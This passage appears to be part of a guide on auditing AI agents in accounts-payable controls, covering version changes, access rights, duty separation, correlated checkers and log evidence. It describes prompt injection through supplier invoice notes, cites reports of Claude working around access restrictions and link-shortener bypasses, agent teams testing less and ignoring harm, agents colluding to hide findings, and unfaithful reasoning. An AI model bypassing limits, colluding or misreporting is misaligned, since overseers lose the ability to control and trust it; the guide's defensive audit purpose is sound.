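Sometimes the old version is no longer available. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that customers may lose access to an ageing model after 15 days without using it. A company can avoid this by sending test invoices to the old model during the first weeks after a switch. Once the vendor has retired the old model, the company can only use another model it has already tested or return to manual matching by three or four full-time clerks.

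### When two versions count as one control

If the auditor can treat the old and new versions as the same control, one set of tests can cover both. Otherwise, each version needs its own sample. AS 2201 treats changes as a factor in a control's risk but does not define how much a control can change before it becomes a new one, so the auditor has to judge this from evidence.

The versions must at least apply the same criteria, have the same authority to approve invoices and send the same kinds of case to people. If the old version could approve invoices only up to $10,000 and the new one is allowed to approve them up to $50,000, the new version is a different control, however accurate it is. The configuration records should also show exactly what changed and that nothing else did.

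Equal scores on the known-answer set are not enough, because the old and new versions may miss different invoices. Suppose the old version catches 450 of the 500 defective invoices, and running it again changes its decisions on 12 of the 500. The new version also catches 450, but it misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. Ordinary variation between runs does not explain 60 differences. If the 30 new misses are for goods that never arrived and the 30 new catches are overcharges of $500, the potential error rises by about $650,000 a year with the same catch rate.

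The auditor should therefore compare the two versions' decisions invoice by invoice and look at the results for each type of defect. If the versions disagree about as often as two runs of the old one do, and the disagreements follow no pattern, the auditor has a good case for treating them as one control. The case is stronger if both versions also process the same week of real invoices, about 2,300, and staff examine every disagreement. This comparison lets a company correct a spelling mistake in the prompt without doubling the audit work. A new model may pass too, but the auditor should expect more evidence, because changing the model can affect decisions on every kind of invoice.

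Small changes can add up. If an agent starts out catching 90% of defects and that rate falls by two percentage points with each of five releases, it ends at 80%, even though each release performs almost as well as the one before. The company should compare each new version with the one the auditor last tested, as well as with the one it replaces.

### Three versions in one year

Suppose the invoice agent has three versions in a calendar year. Version A runs from January to April. Version B begins in May, when the company tells the agent to resolve differences in quantity before flagging them, and the agent starts to explain away real shortages. Version C begins in October, when the company removes that instruction and switches to a new model because the vendor is retiring the old one, and it runs until December.

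| Version | Months | Invoices | Defective invoices | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to April | 40,000 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| B | May to September | 50,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| C | October to December | 30,000 | 600 | 10% | 60 |

For the opinion on ICFR at 31 December, the PCAOB lets the auditor test only version C, provided it meets the relevant control objectives and has run long enough for the auditor to assess it. If version C passes its tests, version B's failures do not by themselves prevent a favourable opinion.

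The audit of the financial statements also covers the 300 defective invoices that version B approved. Auditors need evidence for the whole period in which they rely on a control, so the tests of version C support reliance only from October to December. To rely on the agent earlier in the year, the auditor has to test each of versions A and B or show that it is the same control as a version already tested.

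Version B would fail those tests. The auditor could still rely on A and C for seven months of the year, treat control risk as high from May to September, and check more of that period's 50,000 invoices directly. A single sample spread over the year could hide B's failure. It would suggest that the agent misses about 18% of defective invoices, which is not true of any of the three versions.

AS 2201 sets no minimum for how long C must run before year-end. In three months, C handles 30,000 invoices, about 600 of them defective, so the auditor has plenty to test. A late change leaves less to test. For example, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. If a company waited until the last day to switch, the new model would run for only about three weeks before year-end. The invoice agent would still handle around 6,400 invoices in that time, but an agent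 that reconciles accounts once a month would have run only once. For the ICFR opinion, testing the old version would not make up for the shorter period unless the auditor could treat the two versions as one control. A company that can choose when to switch should therefore do so by early autumn or wait until January.

If the auditor tests C in November, they must also decide what further evidence they need for the weeks up to 31 December. The PCAOB accepts that asking staff may be enough when the risk is low. But staff answers are weak evidence about an agent, because the accounts-payable manager may not know what the vendor has changed. The configuration log and the weekly test results up to year-end are more useful.

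Changes after year-end can matter too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A company that uses the model can keep the same version until 31 December, but may have to replace it before the auditor signs the report. Under AS 2201, the auditor has to ask about changes to controls between year-end and the date of the report. The replacement does not normally affect the opinion on the version running at year-end. But if the company compares the two models and finds that the old one missed a whole type of defect, the auditor has to take that into account, because the weakness already existed on 31 December.

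## Access rights, separation of duties and agents that check other agents

Even if nobody changes the invoice agent all year, it can do damage when its account has more rights than the job needs. The agent has to read invoices, orders and delivery records, and mark each invoice as approved or flagged. If its account can also change suppliers' bank details, a single misunderstanding could send a payment to the wrong bank account. The auditor therefore has to test what the agent can do as well as what it normally does.

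### The agent's account

When a clerk approves an invoice, the accounting system records the clerk's user name. An agent leaves an equally clear trail only if it has its own account. Some companies let several programs share one service account, which is an account for software. KPMG warns that sharing such accounts can weaken the audit trail. If the invoice agent, a payroll program and two administrators all log in as "AP-SERVICE", nobody can tell from the log which of them approved an invoice. The account also needs the combined rights of all its users, so the invoice agent can change salaries.

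*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes that each running copy of an agent have its own permanent identity, a registered purpose and a named owner. The identity shows which copy acted, but the owner remains responsible for what that copy was allowed to do.

An agent should also have only the access rights its task requires, a principle called least privilege. At the consumer-credit company that Guda and colleagues describe, access reviews showed that agents' service accounts had rights no job could justify. The company's procedures were designed for employees with job descriptions and included no way to limit an account to one agent's task, so broad accounts became the default. An auditor could find the same problem even at a company that controls its employees' access well.

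How an agent connects to the company's systems affects where the auditor should look for the agent's access rights. BDO distinguishes three ways of connecting to an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that typically handles a company's accounts, purchasing and stock. It advises auditors to assess whether existing controls, such as user access reviews, cover the agent. The table shows how a review could miss an agent in each case.

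| Connection | How the agent gets its rights | What a review could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the ERP system | From a system role, or from the employee who starts it | The agent may not appear in the list of users |
| Through the user interface | From an ordinary login, which it uses to work through the same screens as staff | The login may look like a person's, or an employee may have lent it their own |
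| Through an application programming interface (API), without any screens | From a service account or a digital key | The list of users may leave out keys, and limits built into the screens may not apply |

The auditor can get lists of users, service accounts and keys directly from each system and compare them with the company's list of agents. The auditor can then compare each agent's rights with the tasks management has approved for it, and have someone use a copy of the agent's account in a test system to try forbidden actions, such as changing a bank account number or approving an invoice above the agent's limit. The ERP system should reject these actions. The agent's own refusal is not enough, because it might respond differently to another request.

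### Who can instruct the agent and who can stop it

Anyone who can get an agent to use its access rights effectively has those rights. Suppose a clerk is not allowed to change bank details but can message an agent that is allowed to. If the agent does what the clerk asks, the clerk can in practice change bank details, even though no access list shows it. An access review therefore has to cover the people who can instruct the agent, edit its prompt or create new agents, as well as the other agents that can send it work.

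Someone also needs to be able to stop the agent. KPMG wants people to be able to intervene in an agent's work or shut it down. Guda and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to have the authority to halt them. An invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but the requirement is sensible for any agent that can release payments.

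Staff need to be able to stop the agent quickly. At 460 invoices in an eight-hour day, a two-hour delay lets the agent handle another 115, worth about $575,000. The auditor can watch staff practice a shutdown and time it. Disabling the agent may not cancel approvals already waiting in the payment run, so the exercise should cover those too.

### Why a supplier's document can mislead an agent

Suppliers have no account in the company's systems, but they write some of the text that the agent reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell commands from information. A supplier could word a note on an invoice as though the company had already dealt with a discrepancy. An ordinary matching program ignores the note because no rule refers to it, but an agent may take it into account. Security researchers use the term prompt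 injection for text written to make an agent misbehave. An honest but badly worded note can have the same effect.

A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent sees. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, a separate step extracted the necessary fields, and the agent never saw the original documents. Some risk remained, because an extracted field can also contain misleading text. For invoices, the company can require the amount field to contain only a number and the date field only a date. But the description must remain free text, because the agent needs it to work out, for example, that five boxes of 100 bolts are 500 bolts.

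The company can also instruct the agent to disregard any commands in documents. This helps, but it is weaker than a technical block because it works only if the model follows the instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Those limits were themselves technical, so even a technical block has to cover every route to the forbidden action. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

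Gong and colleagues tested three designs against 36 simulated attempts at unauthorised financial actions, including wrong recipients, excessive amounts and prompt injections. With no independent check, all 36 succeeded. When the software that coordinated the agent also made some common checks, 20 succeeded. None succeeded when a separate program with fixed rules had to authorise the exact action first. All three designs allowed the eight legitimate actions. The test did not use a real language model, and the third design blocked every attempt largely because its check was mandatory. The test shows which gaps a separate check can close, but not how often attacks on a real agent would work.

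The simplest safeguard is to remove the invoice agent's right to change bank details. The ERP system will then reject the change even if a supplier's note persuades the agent to attempt it.

### How one workflow can merge separate duties

Companies separate duties so that one person cannot both commit a fraud and hide it. One employee adds suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases payments. Anyone who wants to pay an invented supplier then needs accomplices.

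KPMG warns that an agentic workflow can combine such roles in one process. Suppose the company replaces the three employees with three agents, each with its own account and narrow rights. An access review that checks each account separately finds nothing wrong. But if one orchestrator directs all three agents, a single error or misleading document can lead it to add a supplier, approve the invoice and pay it. An employee who can edit the orchestrator's prompt can make it do the same.

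When testing the separation of duties, the auditor should therefore treat the three agents as one user unless a control outside the workflow separates them. For example, the ERP system could block payments to a new supplier until an employee has confirmed the bank details by phone.

COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. An accounts-payable manager who can loosen the matching threshold and also signs off on the results can let a bad invoice through and then approve it. COSO also warns that the rules for routing work can create conflicts. An orchestrator that sends each flagged invoice to the least busy clerk may send one to the clerk who placed the order. The company can prevent this with a fixed rule that excludes anyone who created or changed the order.

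The auditor can test separation of duties without sampling, by using a simple query to search all 120,000 invoices for cases in which the same person, or agents under the same orchestrator, performed two duties that should be separate. The logs must record the real user, so the query wouldn't work with shared accounts.

### Agents that perform IT general controls

Companies can also use agents to perform ITGCs. An agent might check every quarter whether employees still need their access rights, or review software changes before they go live. Like invoice matching, these jobs involve a lot of reading and comparison, but mistakes can have wider effects.

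Suppose a company has 3,000 user accounts, 60 of which it should have closed. A review agent that finds 90% of those 60 leaves six open. If one belongs to a former administrator who can still edit the invoice agent's prompt, the auditor has reason to doubt all 116,664 of the invoice agent's approvals. The review agent's detection rate is a poor measure of this risk, because the risk depends on which six accounts it missed.

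The auditor relies on ITGCs for evidence that nobody has tampered with an agent. If an agent performs those ITGCs, the auditor needs the same evidence about that agent. Suppose one agent reviews access rights, including who can control a second agent, and the second agent approves software changes, including changes to the first. An auditor who tests each agent on the assumption that the other works is arguing in a circle. Anyone who gains control of one agent may be able to use it to gain control of the other.

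COSO likewise says that monitoring systems need monitoring. But adding a third agent to watch the first two doesn't solve the problem, because the third agent also needs monitoring. At some point, the evidence has to come from a person or a fixed program that none of the agents can influence.

Much of this is easy for access reviews, because an ordinary program can compare the personnel department's list of leavers with a list of accounts taken directly from each system. The agent is more useful for the harder question of whether a current employee's rights suit their job. People should review the accounts of agents and their administrators, and no agent should approve its own rights or changes to itself.

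The auditor can first test the controls that do not depend on any agent, then move on to those that do. To test the review agent, the auditor can re-perform part of its review from the original lists, and the company can plant a few accounts that the agent should flag. These tests would miss an access right that someone gained in May and lost in June, because it could be absent from both quarterly reviews. Only a log of changes would show it, and the agents must not be able to alter that log.

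### Why a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake

A company could have a second agent check the first one's approvals. As with running the same agent twice, this helps only if the second check catches invoice errors that the first one misses. Two agents on the same model may misread the same smudged figure or rely on the same misleading note. KPMG points out that people in a team check one another partly because they think differently, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once.

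Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use standard formulas to show how much this matters. If two checkers each miss a share p of defects, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same defects. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 132 of the 2,400 defective invoices (5.5%), compared with 24 if their misses were unrelated. With ρ at 1, both miss the same 240 invoices that the first agent missed, so the second check catches none of them.

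A second formula gives the number of independent checkers that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household give a pollster less information than ten interviews in different households. A correlation of ρ between n results multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, so the formula divides n by that factor. With a correlation of 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.33 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. As the number of checkers grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 at this correlation.

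That limit applies to the average of the checkers' results. If a control stops an invoice when any checker flags it, what matters is how often all the checkers miss the same defect, and the correlation between pairs doesn't determine that. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which each checker misses 10% and the correlation is about 0.44. If no checker can catch certain defects, nine checkers together miss 4.64%, or 111 of the invoices. If defects instead vary gradually in difficulty, nine checkers miss only 0.94%, or 23. A company would have to test at least three checkers on the same invoices to tell which model fits its checkers better.

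Using models from different vendors helps, but they may still tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may differ for checking invoices.

### The procurement case

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records, much like the invoice agent. They consider four faults:

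- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem
- a duplicate invoice has altered payee details
- an operator alters the log of flagged invoices afterwards
- the agent and the agent that audits it secretly cooperate to hide a finding

The table gives the share of the first agent's missed faults that each kind of audit would find and report. These figures come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, not from measurements of real agents.

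| Type of audit | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Altered log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit uses the same model family and ordinary logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| An outside firm uses the same model family and tamper-resistant logs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal audit uses other vendors' models, fixed rules and tamper-resistant logs | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
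| An outside firm uses other vendors' models, fixed rules and tamper-resistant logs | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% depends on two assumptions. One is that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first agent, which means it catches only 9.9% of what the first agent missed. The other is that the internal audit team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied both assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 5.9% leaves out anything the human auditors would find in their own tests, so it is not an estimate of how well an internal audit department would do.

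In this model, changing the checker's technology matters more than changing who employs the checker. An outside firm that uses the same model family finds 8.9% of the hidden instructions, while an internal team that uses other models and fixed rules finds 51.6%. Under a less favourable assumption about the mixed models, the internal team still finds 30.6%.

An auditor can replace these assumptions with a test. Suppose both agents process the same 500 defective invoices and each misses 50. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about five of the same invoices. If they both miss 30 of the same invoices, the correlation between their misses is about 0.56, and the second agent catches only 20 of the 50 that the first one missed. The auditor should repeat the count for each type of defect, because two agents may miss different unclear scans but be misled by the same kind of note.

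The auditor should also ask which model each product uses, because two vendors may build on the same one. If a vendor won't disclose this, Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule is to assume the two systems are not independent.

### Agents that check less when they work in a team

Agents in a team may also do less checking than one agent would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, one agent divided up the work and eight wrote code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but they could not do both.

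With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result on one task therefore does not show that a team will do well on another.

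On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker on the news task.

An invoice workflow could fail in the same way. Three agents could correctly read the invoice, read the warehouse record and compare the two, without any of them checking that a box still holds 100 bolts.

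Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions stressed safety. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system helped more. The most reliable approach combined this with a written safety specification from the coordinating agent. The specification seems to have made the teams' decisions more cautious, though it did not make them test more.

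All the models were Anthropic's and none of the tasks involved accounting, so a company would have to test whether the same measures help its own agents. The solution also conflicts with the separation of duties, because the lead agent on the coding tasks could change any file. In a payment workflow, an agent with that access could alter an invoice record and then approve it. The company could let the lead agent stop a payment but not edit or release one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that restriction, and the lead agent may have helped partly because it could fix problems.

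### A second model, a fixed rule or a person

COSO lists multi-model validation, which compares an AI system's output with that of independent models or fixed algorithms, as a way to make AI controls reliable. COSO doesn't say how different two models must be to count as independent. Comparison with another model also has different weaknesses from comparison with a fixed algorithm.

| Checker | Main strength | Main weakness |
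|---|---|---|
| A second model | It can read free text and check every approval | It may share the first model's mistakes and also raises false alarms |
| A fixed rule | It applies the same test every time, and text cannot talk it out of a result | It checks only what someone wrote it to check, using the data it receives |
| A person | They can question the supplier and notice something nobody expected | They are slow and, as the experiments on reviewers showed, miss many errors |

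A fixed rule does not share a model's blind spots, but if it uses the agent's data, such as the conversion from boxes to bolts, it repeats the agent's mistakes. If the same person wrote the rule and the agent's prompt, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

People are not fully independent checkers either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some cases are hard for both people and agents. A clerk who sees the same blurred scan as the agent may misread the same digit, so the clerk should have the supplier's original file.

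The best choice depends on the type of defect. Suppose half of the 240 defective invoices that the agent approves are for goods that never arrived, and the other half each contain a $500 overcharge hidden in the wording. The fixed rule that blocks payment without an unused delivery record would stop the first 120, provided the warehouse records are accurate, but would leave $60,000 in overcharges.

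A second model that caught half of those overcharges would save $30,000. If it also flagged 1% of the sound invoices, clerks would have to review another 1,164 false alarms, which would cost about $7,800 at ten minutes each and $40 an hour. The second model could save more than it costs, but the auditor may still need to test only the delivery rule, because the overcharges are far below materiality. If the company had no such rule and used the second model to catch missing deliveries, the auditor would have to test how often both models miss the same missing delivery.

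## What records the auditor needs

In January, an auditor may ask why the invoice agent flagged or approved a particular invoice the previous October. By then the company may have replaced the model, and the warehouse may have corrected its delivery record. The company's records are sufficient if someone outside the team can tell from them what the agent saw, did and decided in that case, and which configuration it was running. Auditors' own files must meet a similar test under the PCAOB's AS 1215, which requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to tell from the file what the team did, found and concluded.

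### A record for one invoice

The table shows an invented record for an invoice that bills 100 units at $50 each. The last column shows whether COSO's guidance on generative AI lists each field as one to keep.

| Field | Entry for this invoice | Does COSO list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input documents and versions | Invoice 48213, original PDF, both pages; order 7719, second revision; delivery record 30562 as it stood at 10:42 | Yes |
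| Configuration identifier | Version C, which points to the stored model name, prompt, settings and thresholds | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Order lookup: 100 units at $50. Delivery lookup: 80 units | In part |
| Output | Flag: 20 units billed but not received | Yes |
| Threshold applied | Flag any invoice that bills more units than the warehouse received | In part |
| Result in the accounting system | Payment hold confirmed | No |
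| Human action | Clerk found a second delivery of 20 units and released the invoice | In part |
| Time | 14 October: agent at 10:42, hold at 10:43, clerk at 15:30 | No |
| Identity | The agent's own account; the clerk's user name | No |

The auditor needs the delivery record as the agent saw it, because the warehouse system now shows that all 100 units arrived. An auditor who looked only at today's data would conclude that the agent had flagged a sound invoice by mistake. It is more dangerous if the agent approves an invoice for goods that never came and someone later enters a false delivery, because today's data then make the approval look correct.

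COSO asks companies to keep prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores. If an AI process affects an area of significant impact, COSO also asks for system messages, parameters and the plugins used. These items show what the agent received and how the company had set it up, but they show less of what the agent did. For example, a list of plugins shows that the agent used the delivery lookup, but not which delivery it looked up or what came back. COSO also recommends a reason for each human override and "full audit trails" for transactions that an agent posts unattended. It doesn't specify what a full trail contains, so an auditor should ask explicitly for times and identities.

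The record includes confirmation of the payment hold because a request to another system can fail. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real work sessions of AI coding agents. Of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, but a log of requests alone would have shown them as done. If the same share of the invoice agent's flags failed, about 37 of its 3,336 flagged invoices would have no payment hold. Gong and colleagues therefore separate evidence from before an action, such as the policy and approvals in force, from evidence of what happened afterwards. A company that keeps only the earlier evidence cannot show that the accounting system did what the agent decided.

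*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which staff can open any step of an agent's work and read the exact prompt and output. Employees of the company that makes the platform wrote the paper, and they used the platform for software development, so their account shows that logging in this much detail is feasible but not that it satisfies an auditor.

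### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many agents also give a reason for each decision, such as "approved because the billed and received quantities agree". Like the agent's answers to an auditor's questions, these reasons may not describe what led to the decision. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer may not be better evidence, since research on whether it reflects what drove the answer has had mixed results.

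In one common experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research in which models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it, and some keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A supplier's note that the goods "arrived in full" could similarly influence an invoice agent, which could then give matching quantities as its reason.

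Another test is to remove steps from the written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models and classed the reasoning of most as decorative, because the answer rarely depended on the steps. An exception was o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of its steps were necessary to reach the same answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint.

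Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't get the answer without it. It may be less faithful for routine invoices, because a model may be able to compare two quantities without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

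An explanation can also mislead whoever checks the agent. In a test for *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had a second AI model decide whether to allow a bank customer's referral after the offer had expired. The model wrongly allowed it in 18 of 20 runs when it saw the first agent's reasoning, but in only one of 20 when it did not. This was a single case, and removing the reasoning also shortened the text, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The result is still another reason to have checkers look at the documents first.

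The auditor can test an explanation by changing the fact it mentions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method to investigate thousands of unexpected model behaviours. In 26 of 30 runs, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 runs. The original names had misled it, even though they didn't affect how the code worked.

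For the invoice agent, the auditor could make a test copy of an approved invoice and change the delivery from 100 units to 80. If the agent still approves the invoice in 28 of 30 runs, matching quantities were not the reason it approved the original. Karvonen and colleagues usually ran 5 to 15 such experiments per behaviour, for a total of $1 to $2, so an auditor can afford to do this for every important type of decision. They also found that the cause was often hard to predict when the model's reasoning was visible.

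Where fixed rules make the final decision, the company can do better by having the rule-based program record a reason code, such as "quantity exceeds delivery". Gong and colleagues do this and treat only the code as the auditable explanation. The code is reliable because the rule that produced it also made the decision. It does not explain how the agent read the quantity from the invoice, so the auditor still has to check the quantity against the invoice.

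### Is the log complete and accurate?

A log is information the company produced, so an auditor who uses it as evidence has to test it. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out the PCAOB's amendments on electronic information, which are now in force. The amendments do not deal specifically with AI, but they affect how the auditor tests the supplier's invoice.

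In the invoice record, the agent's log and the warehouse's delivery record come from the company, so the auditor tests their accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. The supplier's PDF comes from outside the company, so AS 1105 as amended requires the auditor to understand where the file came from and how the company received and processed it. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the file or the controls that would prevent this. The auditor should start from the original PDF because the text that the agent extracted from it may contain a mistake.

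To test completeness, the auditor compares the log with the ledger, invoice by invoice and in both directions. Comparing totals is not enough, because both could show 120,000 invoices while 60 are missing from the log and 60 others appear in it twice. An invoice in the ledger without a log entry may have bypassed the agent. A log entry without an invoice in the ledger may be a test, a repeated attempt or an approval that someone later deleted.

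The auditor also needs each entry to be complete. When Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the logs of 48 runs for *DFAH-Bench*, a check of the logs' format found nothing wrong. A check for the tools that each task required detected the deletions in only 24 runs, because the deleted tools were optional in the others. Comparing the logs with a second record, made when each tool finished, revealed the deletions in all 48 runs and raised no false alarms.

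Both records in that test came from the same running program, so the comparison would have missed anything that neither recorded. An auditor can run a better test by comparing the agent's log with the warehouse system's own access log. If the agent's log shows a delivery lookup at 10:42, the warehouse system's log should show a request from the agent's account at the same time.

To test accuracy, the auditor traces entries back to the original documents and the connected systems. The auditor should also find out how the logging software handles failures. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian describes three faults in the logs of his own experiments:

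- The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the program had never sent them that setting.
- When the program could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish defaults from real decisions.
- When decisions varied between runs, the program rewrote the logs and left the tools' results empty, which removed evidence from the cases that most needed explaining.

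The second fault would be serious in the invoice case if the default were "approve". The auditor can check for this fault by giving a test copy of the system an answer it cannot read and looking at what it records. The entry should show an error and no decision, and the accounting system should hold the invoice.

### Who could have altered the log

Even an accurate log is weak evidence if the people it concerns can edit it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could change or invent them without anyone noticing.

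| Grade | Kind of record | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of its work | The agent could leave out or invent anything |
| 1 | An ordinary log that the company or the vendor controls | An administrator or the vendor could rewrite it |
| 2 | A signed log whose fingerprints an outside party also holds | The vendor could invent an entry before it reaches the log |
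| 3 | A signed log from a protected environment that certifies which code ran | Someone could break the protection itself |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. Khan and Kumar K S built such a log and checked about 126,000 events a second. If the invoice agent produced ten events per invoice, the auditor could check a year's log in about ten seconds.

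A chain alone does not stop an administrator who can rewrite the whole log and recalculate every fingerprint, so grade 2 requires an outside party. As a partial measure, the company could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every night. An administrator who changed an October entry in December would then have to explain why the log no longer matched the fingerprint sent in October.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a set of evidence by the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the log is grade 2 but the clerks' releases are in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit, the evidence about released invoices is grade 1 at best. No PCAOB standard requires a particular grade. An ordinary log may be enough if the auditor has tested the access controls and found that nobody who runs the agent can change the log. But if the auditor is worried about fraud by an administrator, those controls may not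 help, because the administrator may control them too.

### What the log leaves out

A record with a high grade can still be incomplete. If the software reads only the first two pages of a three-page invoice, the log can be signed, certified and accurate about those pages but omit a $500 handling charge on the third. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web pages that excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit.

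They therefore want each important record to include a statement of its scope: whether the agent finished reading, which population the record came from, and what the company left out and why. For the October log, the statement might be that the agent read every page of every invoice that arrived through the supplier portal, and that the log excludes 300 paper invoices that clerks handled. The auditor can then test those 300 separately. Without such a statement, the auditor should draw conclusions only about the part that the record demonstrably covers.

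Records of long tasks can also be incomplete, because some logging tools keep only a limited history. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, a limit of 2 MiB per session (about two million characters of plain text) would have lost 48% of the data. Processing one invoice is unlikely to reach such a limit, but spending two days reconciling accounts at month-end might.

### Three meanings of re-performance

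With an agent, re-performance can mean three different procedures, and a company that offers to "replay" a decision may mean any of them.

| Procedure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Possible after the model retires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded steps | The decision follows from the recorded data and model output | Whether the model read the documents correctly | Yes |
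| Running the agent again | How often this configuration repeats the decision | Whether the decision is right | Only if the company has its own copy of the model |
| Doing the match independently | Whether the decision was right | Why the agent made it | Yes |

The auditor replays the recorded steps using the model's logged output instead of running the model again. For invoice 48213, the log records 100 units billed and 80 received. The threshold requires a flag for that difference, which matches the recorded decision. If the log had shown an approval, the auditor would know that either the software had misapplied the threshold or the log was wrong. But the replay would also succeed if the model had misread 180 billed units as 100, because it starts from the misread number.

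To run the agent again, the auditor needs the same configuration and a frozen copy of the data. Khatchadourian recommends deciding beforehand how to handle requests that the frozen copy does not cover.

A few matching runs are weak evidence that an agent is consistent or correct. An agent that approves an invoice in nine runs out of ten will give the same answer three times in a row 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). An agent may also be consistently wrong. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a small model made the same decision about a $20 difference on all three runs, although the rule required a different decision for differences of $10 or more. A different answer on a second run doesn't show that the original decision was wrong either, since the second run may be the mistaken one.

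The independent match is closest to what auditors usually mean by re-performance. The auditor compares the documents as they stood at 10:42, without looking at the agent's answer. Only this one of the three tests whether the decision was correct. The auditor should then check that the documents in the log are the same ones the auditor used, in case the agent relied on another order's delivery.

An auditor testing whether the control worked should therefore rely mainly on independent matches and use the other two procedures to investigate the errors those matches find. Retiring the model mostly affects those investigations. Suppose the vendor has retired version B's model by January, when the auditor finds version B's wrong approvals from the summer. The auditor can still count the errors from the documents, but can no longer run version B on slightly altered invoices to find out which kinds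 of shortage it explained away or whether its misses were random. Tests on the new model wouldn't answer those questions, because it may behave differently.

The company can avoid part of this loss by testing the old version before the vendor withdraws it. It should run the known-answer set several times, repeat the decisions that staff have questioned, and save the complete results. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep its files and the software needed to run them.

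### Retention, privacy and cost

AS 1215 generally requires auditors to keep their files for seven years from the date they allow the company to use their report, but it does not bind the company. The SEC requires management to keep evidence that reasonably supports its conclusion on ICFR, but does not specify how many years to keep an agent's logs. COSO also asks for enough evidence to support the control's design and operation, without setting a period.

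The company should keep each record at least as long as the invoice it concerns, since re-performance is difficult without both. It must keep the configuration files just as long, because the auditor can't tell what "Version C" was once the company has deleted the prompt. If a vendor keeps the log, the company should check how soon the vendor deletes it and export it before then. The auditor should copy the full records of the tested invoices into the audit file, because the company may not still have them years later.

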